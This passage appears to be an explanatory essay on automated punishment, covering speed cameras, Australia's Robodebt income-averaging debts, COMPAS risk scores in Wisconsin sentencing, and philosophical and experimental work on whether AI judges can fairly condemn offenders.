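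In Britain, speeding is a criminal offence even when a camera detects it. The police normally have 14 days to send a notice to the car's registered keeper, who then has 28 days to name the driver. The driver usually faces a £100 fine and three penalty points, or can take a course instead if the offence was minor. A keeper can be prosecuted for refusing to name the driver.

The human check is sometimes a formality. In 2012 The Baltimore Sun reported that a police officer had approved a speeding ticket for a driver in Baltimore even though the camera's video showed the car stopped at a red light. But even a cursory check may reassure people. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about legal decisions such as bail and sentencing. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human's, but the difference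 disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal.

### Does low condemnation explain the tolerance?

Majorities often support speed cameras. In 2025 the motoring organisation CAA South Central Ontario reported that 73% of drivers in Ontario, Canada, favoured them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed residents of Washington, D.C., and found that 76% favoured them.

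Speed cameras can still meet fierce opposition. Vandals repeatedly cut down one Toronto camera, and Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called the cameras a "cash grab" before the province banned them in November 2025. In France, the interior minister said in January 2019 that the yellow vest protests had disabled almost 60% of the country's speed cameras.

The most common complaint is that governments use cameras to raise money. People also complain that the cameras make mistakes, that a flat fine is hardest on the poor, that the notice arrives too late to slow anyone down, and that owners pay for other people's driving. Some American drivers have argued in court that they have a right to confront their accuser and cannot cross-examine a camera. This argument comes closest to a demand for a human, but it concerns whether the evidence is reliable, not who should punish.

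People may tolerate speed cameras because a camera fine hardly condemns anyone, so they don't miss a human who could express disapproval. New York's fine, which is charged to the owner and carries no points, fits this explanation well, but Britain and Ontario do not. British drivers get points for a criminal offence, yet the cameras have survived for more than thirty years. Ontario also charged owners and gave no points, but politicians still abolished the cameras. These places differ in many other ways, but leaving blame out of the penalty is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to keep cameras in use.

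It probably matters more that most people do not think speeding is seriously wrong. Carlsmith and colleagues found that people want harsher punishment for more serious wrongs. Few want to see a driver suffer for doing 41 in a 30 zone, so an automated fine leaves little desire for retribution unsatisfied. Drivers can also look at the photograph, and most of them know they were speeding. People who received Robodebt notices had much less reason to accept the computer's calculation.

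### How averaging produced false debts

Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, pays many benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Tax office records showed earnings over a longer period, usually a year. From 2015 Centrelink used computers to compare these records with what recipients had reported. If the two differed and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the system could spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treat the average as the person's real income.

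Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the second half. She claims a benefit only while unemployed. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She reports her earnings honestly and correctly receives $500 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of $6,500.

Her earnings for the year are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system calculates her benefit as if she had earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was unemployed. On that income her benefit would have been cut by half of $900, or $450, leaving her with $50. She appears to have received $450 too much in each of those 13 fortnights, so she gets a demand for $5,850 although she owes nothing.

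Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few welfare recipients do. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out in The Conversation that in 2015–16 about 500,000 people started receiving Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and 325,000 stopped. Almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income. Whiteford also argued, according to the Australian National University, where he works, that averaging contradicted long-standing social security law and policy.

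The system also reversed the burden of proof. Australian Times reported that recipients had 21 days to explain the difference or face an assessment and a 10% recovery fee. For the woman in the example, the fee would raise the demand to $6,435, almost everything she had received. Centrelink's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months, but some of the alleged overpayments were at least six years old, and many people paid.

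In a court case over one of these debts, Victoria Legal Aid set out the chain of guesses behind the debt. The government assumed that the recipient had earned the same average amount every fortnight, inferred from this that she had misreported her income, and concluded that she had been overpaid and owed the difference. The tax record could not prove any of this because it did not show when she had earned the money. The government conceded the case in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared the debt invalid.

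By then Robodebt had run for more than four years and had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. SBS reported that the government had wrongly taken about $721 million of this from recipients. Public anger had not stopped the scheme. The legal magazine LSJ recounts that Centrelink was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016, when newspapers were already reporting the distress they caused. The notices continued for almost three more years, until the government faced defeat in court.

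### Debts that felt like punishments

Robodebt did not formally punish anyone. A demand to repay an overpayment is supposed to correct the account, and it applies equally to someone who made an innocent mistake. No court had convicted the recipients of an offence, and only the 10% fee looked like a penalty.

The royal commission found that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this finding in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he received the report. Each debt implied an accusation, because a person could owe the money only if she had misreported her earnings. The collection methods were also frightening. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes demands from debt collectors and the seizure of tax refunds. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick each lost a son to suicide after he received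 robodebt notices, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*.

An automated letter can therefore make people feel condemned even if nobody meant to condemn them. The letter came from the government, and the recipients took the accusation to be the government's. They presumably did not think that a computer disapproved of them, so a machine's inability to disapprove is little comfort.

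### The search for a culprit

Robodebt has little in common with the responsibility gap that Matthias described, although its name suggests that a robot was to blame. The system did not learn anything or surprise its makers. It divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and anyone who knew how irregularly many welfare recipients work could have predicted the false debts. Officials and ministers had proposed, approved and defended the method, so it was reasonable to look for a human culprit.

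Australia's new government, elected in May 2022, set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that August under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. Her report in July 2023 found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. In a sealed section, she referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. Hundreds of people complained to the official who oversees the anti-corruption commission. The official found that the commission's head had stayed involved in the decision despite a professional connection to one of the six, and in April 2025 the commission began an investigation without him.

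The commission published its findings on 11 March (NACC, 2026). It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing a submission to Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. Morrison had failed to realise that the advice he received was misleading, but the commission attributed this to failings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

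The NACC did not refer anyone to prosecutors. It explained that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because criminal courts could not hear key admissions that people had made during the investigation. An inquiry that can compel people to answer questions can learn more than the police, but prosecutors may be unable to use those answers at trial, so victims may learn the truth without getting a conviction.

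The findings also don't closely match the harm. The commission found that the two officials had misled colleagues and an investigator, but did not find that either had wronged the people who received the notices. A mother whose son died may want someone to answer for his death, but misleading a public servant about a budget proposal is a different kind of wrong. Danaher's worry about thin links between a person's fault and a machine's harm applies even to this simple calculation, because several departments and years of decisions lay between the officials' conduct and each letter.

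Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, called the findings "a rare moment of accountability" but said many people would find the lack of criminal referrals hard to reconcile with the harm, which sounds like a demand for punishment. Other critics focused more on preventing a repeat. The Point (2026) reported calls to fix the anti-corruption commission and protect whistleblowers, and Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argued that repairing the system would take much more. Nobody seems to have surveyed the recipients to find out how many wanted punishment and how many wanted reform.

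Compensation was easier to obtain than punishment, though still slow. A first settlement paid victims about $112 million in 2022. The victims' lawyers challenged it after the royal commission uncovered evidence the lawyers had not seen, including evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigators. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average is roughly $3,800 each before the company that funded the case takes any share. The larger payments, which depend on individual assessments, are not due to begin until mid-2028.

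The search for culprits helped victims get more money, because evidence of what officials had done strengthened the legal claim. But the settlement did not provide the condemnation some victims wanted. The government agreed to pay without admitting liability, although its attorney-general, Rowland, had called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. She was blaming the previous government, which her party had defeated. The judge who approved the settlement came closer to an official rebuke, criticising officials as insulated and detached from the consequences of their actions.

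### What rule-breakers want

The woman in the example had done nothing wrong, and people who have broken a rule may feel differently about being punished by a machine. In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let rule-breakers choose who would punish them.

Participants played 20 rounds of a public goods game, a standard economics experiment. Four players each received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every point in the project returned half a point to each of the four, so contributing a point made the group richer but left the contributor half a point worse off. The rules required each player to contribute all 200. Anyone who gave less had to choose whether a computer or a fifth player would punish them. The fifth player served as the judge and contributed nothing.

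The experiment had three versions. In the first, the computer and the judge had to follow the same table of penalties, so a player who had contributed 100 points might lose 95 whichever he chose. In the second, there were two tables, one of them harsher by 55 points, or about two euros. The computer picked a table at random, while the judge could decide which to use. In the third, players did not know beforehand how many points they would lose.

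Rule-breakers preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be and had broken the rule badly. They may just have been choosing the better odds. In the second version, the computer gave them an even chance of the milder penalty, whereas a judge angry with someone who had kept all 200 points might choose the harsher one. If so, rule-breakers avoid a human punisher because a human cares about what they did, which is the same reason a retributivist might want one.

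Players generally rated penalties from the computer and the judge as similarly fair, but they thought a mild penalty was fairer when the human judge had chosen it. The computer picked at random, so its leniency was luck, but people apparently give a person credit for mercy. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) found a similar split in an experiment about redistributing money. More than 60% of the people affected chose an algorithm to make the decision, yet they rated humans' decisions more favourably.

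Locci and Massoni's judges were usually reluctant to hand the decision to the computer, but they were more willing when they could not choose the size of the penalty. They seem to have valued the power to choose more than the act of punishing. If real judges and officials feel the same way, they may resist a machine that sets sentences but welcome one that issues fixed fines.

The experiment was fairly small. Its analysis covers 1,761 decisions about contributing, which implies roughly 110 participants, including the judges. Breaking the rule made little financial sense in the first version, since a player in the example table who kept back 100 points gained 50 and lost 95. Some of the rule-breakers may therefore have misunderstood the game. In the second version, picking the right punisher saved a player at most about two euros, so it's hard to know what someone facing prison would choose.

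### What onlookers expect

People who only watch a punishment aren't harmed if it is harsh, and may care more about its effect on others. In *Perceptions of Justice*, Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024) asked 209 people, mostly students and their friends and relatives, how well a penalty would discourage an offence. Some read about a person who refused to pick up after a dog and got two hours of community service. Others read about a person who set fire to dry grass, burned ten hectares of forest and got a year in prison. Each penalty was the same whether a judge or an AI program had set it. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (does not discourage people at all) to 7 (discourages them a lot).

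| Offence | Judge | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dog waste | 3.84 | 5.07 |
| Setting fire to dry grass | 4.37 | 3.94 |

Participants expected the AI's penalty to discourage dog owners considerably more than the judge's. For the fire, they expected the judge's penalty to be slightly more of a deterrent, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They thought the dog owner's penalty was equally fair whether the AI or the judge had set it, so perceived fairness does not explain why they expected the AI's penalty to deter dog owners more.

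Grolleau and colleagues suggest that people may regard a judge as a moral authority who can explain why a serious crime such as arson is wrong. Moral explanation hardly matters for a minor offence such as leaving dog waste, where people may simply want a quick, consistent penalty. This fits the tolerance of speed cameras. But Grolleau and colleagues call the explanation speculative, and the survey included no questions that could test it. Participants might instead have assumed that arsonists are too disturbed for any penalty to deter, whoever sets it.

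An age gap between the two groups also weakens the arson comparison. Participants who read about the AI were 43 years old on average, and those who read about the judge were 30. Random assignment very rarely produces such a large gap between groups of this size, so the assignment may have gone wrong. The researchers adjusted for age and got similar results, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

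Neither experiment settles whether onlookers care who punishes, apart from how well the punishment deters. Grolleau and colleagues asked what would discourage other people, but someone can expect a machine to deter offenders well and still want a judge to tell an arsonist what he has done. Locci and Massoni recorded what the punished and the judges wanted, but do not report whether the players who had contributed everything cared who punished those who had not.

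A guilty person may reasonably prefer to be penalised by a machine, without questions or anger, but an innocent person is more likely to need a human who will listen, look at an old payslip and cancel the demand. Robodebt treated people who had reported their income honestly as if they had no defence worth hearing, and many of them spent months trying to find someone at Centrelink who would listen.

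## AI in criminal sentencing

A criminal sentence is supposed to condemn the offender, which a speeding fine hardly does. A judge tells the offender in public that he did wrong, and the length of the sentence indicates how wrong it was. If a machine can't condemn someone in this way, people who want retribution have a reason to keep machines out of sentencing, and that reason doesn't apply to speed cameras. So far, courts have mostly used software for the narrower task of predicting who will commit another crime.

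### Paul Zilly and Eric Loomis

In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in county jail, followed by supervision. Before sentencing, the state's corrections department gave Judge Babler a report that included a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Babler thought the score was "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

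Zilly appealed, and his public defender called the program's creator, Brennan, as a witness. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which Outlook India reprinted, Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and did not like the idea of a court using it as the sole evidence for a decision. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that term without COMPAS. By his own account, the score had added six months, which was only part of the difference between the original sentence and the plea deal.

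The other well-known Wisconsin case also began in 2013, when police arrested Eric Loomis in a car that had recently been used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and no contest to driving the car without its owner's consent. The New York Times' *When an Algorithm Helps Send You to Prison* (2017) notes that neither crime requires prison. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its charts. The judge cited this among other reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. The judge also considered charges that had been dismissed, since prosecutors maintained that Loomis had driven the car during the shooting.

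In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information about him as an individual. The COMPAS program scored him by comparing him with groups of similar people, and its owner kept the method secret, so he could not check the result. He also objected that the program took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his arguments. The majority concluded that the score had not been decisive, because the trial judge had independent reasons for refusing probation. The court also ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it required warnings about the program's limits.

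Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" a COMPAS score but may not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply. Slobogin, an expert quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, said that, all else being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison. A judge who has seen a score can't sentence as if she hadn't, and Judge Babler could only estimate afterwards what he would have done without it.

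Both judges formally kept the whole decision. COMPAS did not propose a number of years, and each judge announced the sentence as his own, which met any demand for a human to punish Zilly or Loomis. But the score affected the judges' reasons, by making part of each sentence depend on crimes that the two men had not committed and might never commit.

### Longer sentences for predicted crimes

Suppose two men steal identical lawnmowers for the same reasons, and a program rates one as far more likely to steal again. Some philosophers argue that no plausible theory of punishment supports giving that man a longer sentence.

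When two thefts are equally wrong, retributivism does not support a longer sentence for the thief who is more likely to reoffend. A tendency to steal does not make a past theft more harmful, and it does not necessarily make the thief more to blame. It may even be a reason to blame him less. The questionnaire for COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, includes questions about how old the offender was when his parents separated and whether a parent or sibling has ever been arrested. If his risk is high because of such things, much of it was outside his control.

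A theory that justifies punishment as condemnation has a similar problem. If a court could condemn a disposition to steal as well as a theft, it could punish people with that disposition who have never stolen anything.

Prison may not reduce crime overall, which is a problem for theories that justify punishment by its results. David Roodman reviewed the research in 2017, and his best estimate was that additional imprisonment has no effect on crime in the United States. Prison prevents crimes while people are inside, but it seems to make them more likely to offend after release. One study found that California's "three strikes" law, which imposes very long sentences on repeat offenders, did deter about 31,000 crimes a year. It cost about $4.6 billion, or roughly $148,000 for each crime deterred, and a later estimate was that spending the same money on police would have prevented about a million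 crimes.

Boonin defines punishment as a response to an offence. Extra months for predicted crimes are not punishment under this definition, because they respond to a prediction rather than an offence.

The retributive part of this argument is persuasive, but the part about results is weaker. Roodman's estimate is an average, and a risk score is meant to pick out the people whose imprisonment would prevent the most crime. The effect for them could be well above zero. If the effect is zero for everyone, that is a reason not to lengthen anybody's sentence, whether or not a computer was involved. The point about definitions would not stop a government from holding dangerous people longer and calling it preventive detention, although the government would then have to defend the detention without claiming that they deserved it.

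The argument also applies to human judges, who were making predictions long before COMPAS. Wisconsin judges must consider the need to protect the public as well as the gravity of the offence. The argument is against punishing people for risk, so it would not apply to a program that estimated how much punishment a crime deserved.

Ordinary people seem to agree with the retributivists on this point. In experiments by Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, the risk of reoffending hardly affected the sentences participants chose. Someone who wants a thief to get what he deserves could therefore object to COMPAS because it measures the risk of reoffending, without objecting to the use of machines in sentencing.

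### When judges overrule the score

Risk scores can also shorten sentences. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. Software scored each offender's risk of reoffending and recommended alternatives such as probation for those at low risk. The recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

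Judges could overrule the software and often did. When the judge and the software both favoured an alternative to jail, about 14% of offenders reoffended. When the software recommended an alternative but the judge chose jail, almost 26% did. The lead researcher, Yi-Jen Ho, concluded that following the software's advice reduces reoffending. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because judges may have known something worrying about the people they jailed that the software did not take into account. Those people might have reoffended more often whatever their sentence.

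Some of these judges may have overruled the software for retributive reasons, not because they disagreed about risk. A judge can accept that an elderly fraudster will never offend again and still think he deserves jail for stealing from his clients. If the judge jails him for that reason, his later good behaviour would not show that the decision was a mistake. Tulane University does not report the judges' reasons, so the number of such cases is unknown.

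However, judges were more likely to use their discretion to refuse the recommended alternative when the offender was black. Black offenders received alternatives 6% less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. Ho found that judges treated the two groups about equally when they went by the risk scores alone. The racial difference in Virginia therefore came from judges' discretion, which a defender of human judges would most want to protect.

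### What courts leave to AI now

No court had let a fully independent AI decide criminal cases by July 2025, according to *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (2025). American courts use algorithms to advise judges, though some judges have stopped using them out of distrust.

Other countries use software more directly in sentencing. Malaysia has used algorithms to work out sentences in cases including rape and drug possession. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes systems in China that use past decisions to formulate judgments for human judges. The European Union's AI Act classifies the use of AI in the administration of justice as high-risk.

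Judges in these systems still make the final decision. But a judge who receives a finished draft that specifies a prison term can easily get through her cases by accepting it, and a court could come to depend on the software without anyone deciding that it should.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

The philosopher Isaac Taylor thinks such a court would lose something valuable even if every sentence stayed the same. He imagines two judges who give the same offender the same sentence. Judge Judy considers the facts of each case and decides on a sentence, while Judge Joe has resolved always to impose whatever an algorithm recommends. Taylor argues that only Judy condemns the offender.

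On Taylor's account, a judge condemns an offender only if the sentence is really the judge's own. Joe has given up control over his sentences. When he gives one robber five years and another three, he is not expressing an opinion that the first robbery was worse, because he has no opinion about it. He also has not formed the disapproval that comes from thinking a case through.

Taylor adds that a judge has to speak for the community. Judy can do so because she holds a public office and is supposed to apply the community's values. But neither Joe nor the public chose the number that the algorithm recommends and the offender hears. The algorithm's designers are responsible for it, or perhaps nobody is if the algorithm learned from data.

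The philosopher Jesper Ryberg doubts that sentencing has to condemn the offender, and he also doubts that Joe fails to do so. The court already tells the offender that he did wrong by convicting him. Many philosophers also think that the punishment itself expresses condemnation, and that a longer term expresses more of it. If a robber deserves the condemnation that two years in prison conveys, a court can convey it by imposing that sentence, however it arrived at the figure.

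Ryberg also points out that Joe can say exactly what Judy says. He can tell the robber that the robbery was wrong and that he must go to prison for it. He has sat through the trial, so he may well be disgusted by the crime. Judy probably feels very little about the tenth shoplifter of the week, and may pity some of the people she sentences, but it would be odd to conclude from this that she had not condemned them.

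Judges do not always control the sentences they impose. Some countries have fixed fines for shoplifting and minor traffic offences, so the judge does not work out the amount, and judges sometimes have to apply "three strikes" laws that they strongly oppose. Ryberg thinks judges still condemn the offender in these cases. He also imagines a president who apologises to a minority that the state has mistreated and has an algorithm calculate the compensation. Using the algorithm does not seem to make the apology less genuine.

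### Can a judge make the sentence her own?

Ryberg is right that a judge doesn't need to feel anything in particular, but his comparisons help Joe less than they seem to. A legislature chose the fixed fine, so the amount expresses the community's opinion of shoplifting. The same is true of a "three strikes" law, even if the judge dislikes it. If Joe follows a company's secret formula, no elected official has approved the amount, and the community has not expressed an opinion.

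The compensation in Ryberg's example also differs from a prison sentence. It measures what the victims lost, which an accountant could calculate without blaming anyone. The length of a prison sentence is part of the court's message to the offender, because it indicates how serious the wrong was. Letting a program choose that length is more like letting it decide how much wrongdoing the president should admit.

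A judge who adopts a sentence recommended by a machine can still exercise her own judgment. Suppose the program recommends five years for a robber. The judge reads the file, compares the case with others and agrees that five years is right. She can explain to the robber why he is getting more than the man she sentenced last week, and she would have changed the number if she had disagreed. Her use of the program is then no worse than using sentencing guidelines or a colleague's advice. But if she would have imposed fifteen years as readily as five, she has told him only that robbery is wrong, which he knew from the conviction, and not how wrong his robbery was.

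The murder victim's brother wanted a human punisher, and Joe might satisfy him, at least until he learned that Joe would have announced whatever number appeared on the screen. The murderer might also find it easier to dismiss a sentence that nobody could explain to him. Experiments by Funk and colleagues suggest that victims care whether the offender understands his punishment.

Most people may not examine the human check this closely. In the experiment by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, even a minimal check made algorithmic decisions seem as fair as human ones overall. If people care as little about the quality of the check when they think about condemnation, Joe will satisfy them. But the experiment measured only perceived fairness, which is different from condemnation.

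### The case for full automation

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, goes further than Ryberg and defends letting an algorithm set the sentence. Someone would enter the offence and the relevant details about the offender, the program would return a sentence such as "four months imprisonment", and the court would carry it out.

Thomsen argues that a well-designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, and that there is a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest. He concludes that courts should use the program unless there are stronger reasons against it. He thinks people are bad at weighing many factors at once and tend to rely on mental shortcuts, which they rationalise afterwards, whereas a program can apply the same weights in every case.

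People would still make many of the decisions. Prosecutors would choose the charge, which can greatly affect the sentence. A judge would have to decide whether there were mitigating circumstances, because the program could adjust the sentence for them but not recognise them.

Thomsen would have experts write the program's rules by hand from a theory of just sentencing, and publish them, rather than have the program learn from past cases. Machine learning works well when there are many examples with known right answers, such as records of whether it rained. He does not consider past sentences right answers, because courts have often punished people too harshly, and a program that learned from them would repeat the injustice more consistently.

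Published rules would answer part of Taylor's objection. If a legislature debated and adopted them, the sentence would express the community's judgement much as a fixed fine does. Thomsen does not discuss any objections about condemnation, but his proposal is easier to defend against Taylor than having a judge obey a secret formula.

Experts disagree about which theory of sentencing is correct, so Thomsen suggests combining several, weighting each by how likely it is to be true. If experts give three theories probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, and those theories imply prison sentences of 30, 180 and 135 days, the weighted average is 0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135, or about 101 days. A fuller version would also allow for theories on which punishing too much is worse than punishing too little.

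This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but it produces an odd kind of condemnation. None of the three theories implies that the offender deserves 101 days. If he asked what he had done to deserve that number, the answer would be that people disagree and somebody averaged their views. Legislatures and panels of judges also compromise, but they can at least defend the compromise as their own decision.

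Thomsen advises against trying automated sentencing in some countries because of what he calls penal populism. Politicians win votes by promising harsher punishment, and judges use their discretion to soften the results. A government under this pressure would probably write harsh rules into the program, with no judge to moderate them. He thinks automated sentencing is desirable in theory but might make punishment less just in practice.

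Voters who think judges are too lenient might welcome a machine that cannot take pity on anyone, just as the more vengeful Americans in Stein's experiment were more willing to support a drone strike. However, Thomsen cites no survey of such voters' views on automated sentencing.

### Measuring the fairness gap

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether Americans think AI judges are less fair than human ones. In their first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 participants each read about one decision, in which a man sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail after police found marijuana in his car, or a light sentence for manslaughter. In the manslaughter story, he had waved a gun during a bank robbery and the teller had died of a heart attack.

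John always lost, and in the manslaughter case he received the maximum of 15 years. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided the case, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The averages in the table are calculated from the published regression results.

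| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Participants rated the algorithm as less fair in all three cases. The gap was largest for the manslaughter sentence, as one would expect if people especially want a human to punish a serious crime. But the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance, and the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a large difference. Even for the manslaughter sentence, the algorithm's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale.

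A second experiment, in March 2021, gave 5,086 people only the bail story. The algorithm scored 0.58 points lower than the human for fairness. A hearing raised the score by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.30, and each helped the algorithm about as much as it helped the human. An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision therefore seemed as fair as a human who did neither, which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call "algorithmic offsetting".

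Raising an algorithm's score to match a human judge's would be harder in a criminal court, where the offender usually has a hearing already. A human judge who held a hearing and explained the decision still scored higher than an algorithm that did both.

The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's point of view accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he'd had a chance to speak accounted for only 2%. The researchers inferred that AI judges might come to seem as fair as human ones if people learned that the AI judges were more accurate.

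That inference is reasonable for bail, but bail is not punishment. The court hasn't convicted John of anything and is supposed to consider only whether he will flee or commit another crime, so participants had no reason to want him condemned. The same analysis of the manslaughter case might have turned out differently. Even for bail, roughly 30% of the gap remained unexplained. Participants also judged whether the procedure was fair and were not asked what the teller's family was owed.

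### Empathy and consistency

The Swiss experiment in *Heartless Rulez!* tested which qualities make an AI judge more acceptable. From 2021 to 2023, 793 students at the universities of Zurich and Lucerne read about an AI that decided on its own whether to convict someone of an assault that had caused minor injuries. The AI always reached the same decision for the same events in some versions but not in others. In some versions it could empathise with the accused and the victim, and this influenced its decision. Most students read all four combinations, which gave 3,007 ratings.

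Empathy and consistency both made the AI judge more acceptable to students, and empathy mattered more. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large among students who highly valued connections with other people as among those who placed little value on them. Students who were keen on new technology were generally more accepting of the AI judge, but consistency did not matter reliably more to them than to other students.

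The AI in the story had empathy for both sides, so the result is hard to connect with retribution. A student who wanted mercy could value its understanding of why the accused had lashed out, and one who wanted retribution could value its understanding of what the victim had suffered. The experiment also concerned the verdict, not the sentence. Because it had no human judge for comparison, it can't show whether an AI with empathy would be as acceptable as a person.

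*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which participants trusted a robot judge that showed empathy towards the defendant as much as they trusted a human judge. They were equally willing to accept its sentence.

### When the judge and the AI disagree

In their experiments, Watamura, Liu and Ioku asked participants to imagine serving in a murder trial in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence. A judge and an AI had both seen the evidence, but one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants chose a number from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

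In the first experiment, some participants read about a woman who had strangled her violent husband in his sleep to escape his abuse, and others read about a woman who had strangled hers because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a son had killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. The researchers expected people to follow the human judge more than the AI when there were mitigating circumstances, which seem to call for human understanding.

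The circumstances made a large difference. The average score was 3.4 for the abused wife and 5.2 for the resentful one. It was 3.6 for the son whose mother wanted to die and 6.0 for the other son. Whether the judge had recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, or the reverse, made no reliable difference.

This shows that participants did not favour the judge over the AI, but it doesn't show that they trusted either. People who ignored both recommendations would have produced the same result, and there was no comparison group that received no recommendation. The researchers also excluded 948 of the 1,735 participants in the first experiment and 871 of the 1,731 in the second for failing questions about the story. Those who remained had read carefully and may have been unusually inclined to make up their own minds.

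More importantly for retribution, a human participant still decided every case, so even someone who insisted on a human punisher could take advice from an AI.

The severity of a sentence may affect how much people rely on AI advice. In one earlier study by Hayashi and colleagues, as described by Watamura and colleagues, participants acted as jurors in the trial of a man accused of robbery and murder. They considered sentencing requests from both human experts and an AI, but relied more on the human experts when they wanted a heavier sentence in more crucial decisions. They may have felt that severe punishment should come from people, or they may have just wanted to be surer before imposing it.

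None of the three research teams measured retributiveness. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked about trust in legal authorities, the Swiss team asked about attitudes to people and technology, and the Japanese team checked whether participants had noticed the mitigating circumstances. It is therefore unknown whether people who most want offenders to suffer are more or less opposed to AI judges than others are.

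### How much better would an AI judge have to be?

Some people may object to AI judges because they expect mistakes, while others may object however well the judges perform. The economists Chan and Kurtis (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these groups and to compare AI judges directly with autonomous weapons. They registered it as *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* and planned to survey about 1,500 American adults in May 2026, but no results seem to have been published.

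Each participant considers either AI weapons or AI judges. The AI either acts alone or has human oversight, where a person authorises each decision or can override it. This makes four groups of 375 people.

Participants first choose between the present system, in which humans decide, and an AI system with no stated difference in results. The researchers then offer improvements of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. They offer anyone who still refuses improvements of 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The switching point is the smallest improvement a person accepts. Someone who turns down an AI judge that makes the public 5% safer but accepts one that makes it 10% safer has a switching point of 10%.

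The researchers repeat this for three kinds of improvement. For judges, these are public safety, equal treatment of different groups, and cost. For weapons, they are military success, protection of civilians, and cost. A person who refuses every improvement of one kind is a "never-switcher" for that kind, and a person who refuses every improvement of all three kinds is a never-switcher overall. Someone might accept an AI judge that treated black and white defendants much more equally but refuse one that only saved money. The researchers later ask about such trade-offs, including how much safety people would give up for more equal treatment.

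Participants also complete a task involving money, because stating an opinion costs nothing. The researchers have set aside $100 for an organisation that opposes the use of AI in the field the participant considered, such as Stop Killer Robots for the weapons groups. Participants can cancel the donation, halve it, leave it unchanged, raise it to $150, double it, or let a computer choose at random. They get the largest bonus, 75 cents, for leaving it unchanged and nothing for cancelling or doubling it, so they have to give up money to express a strong view. However, the researchers will carry out only one participant's choice, so the expected amount each person gives up is very small.

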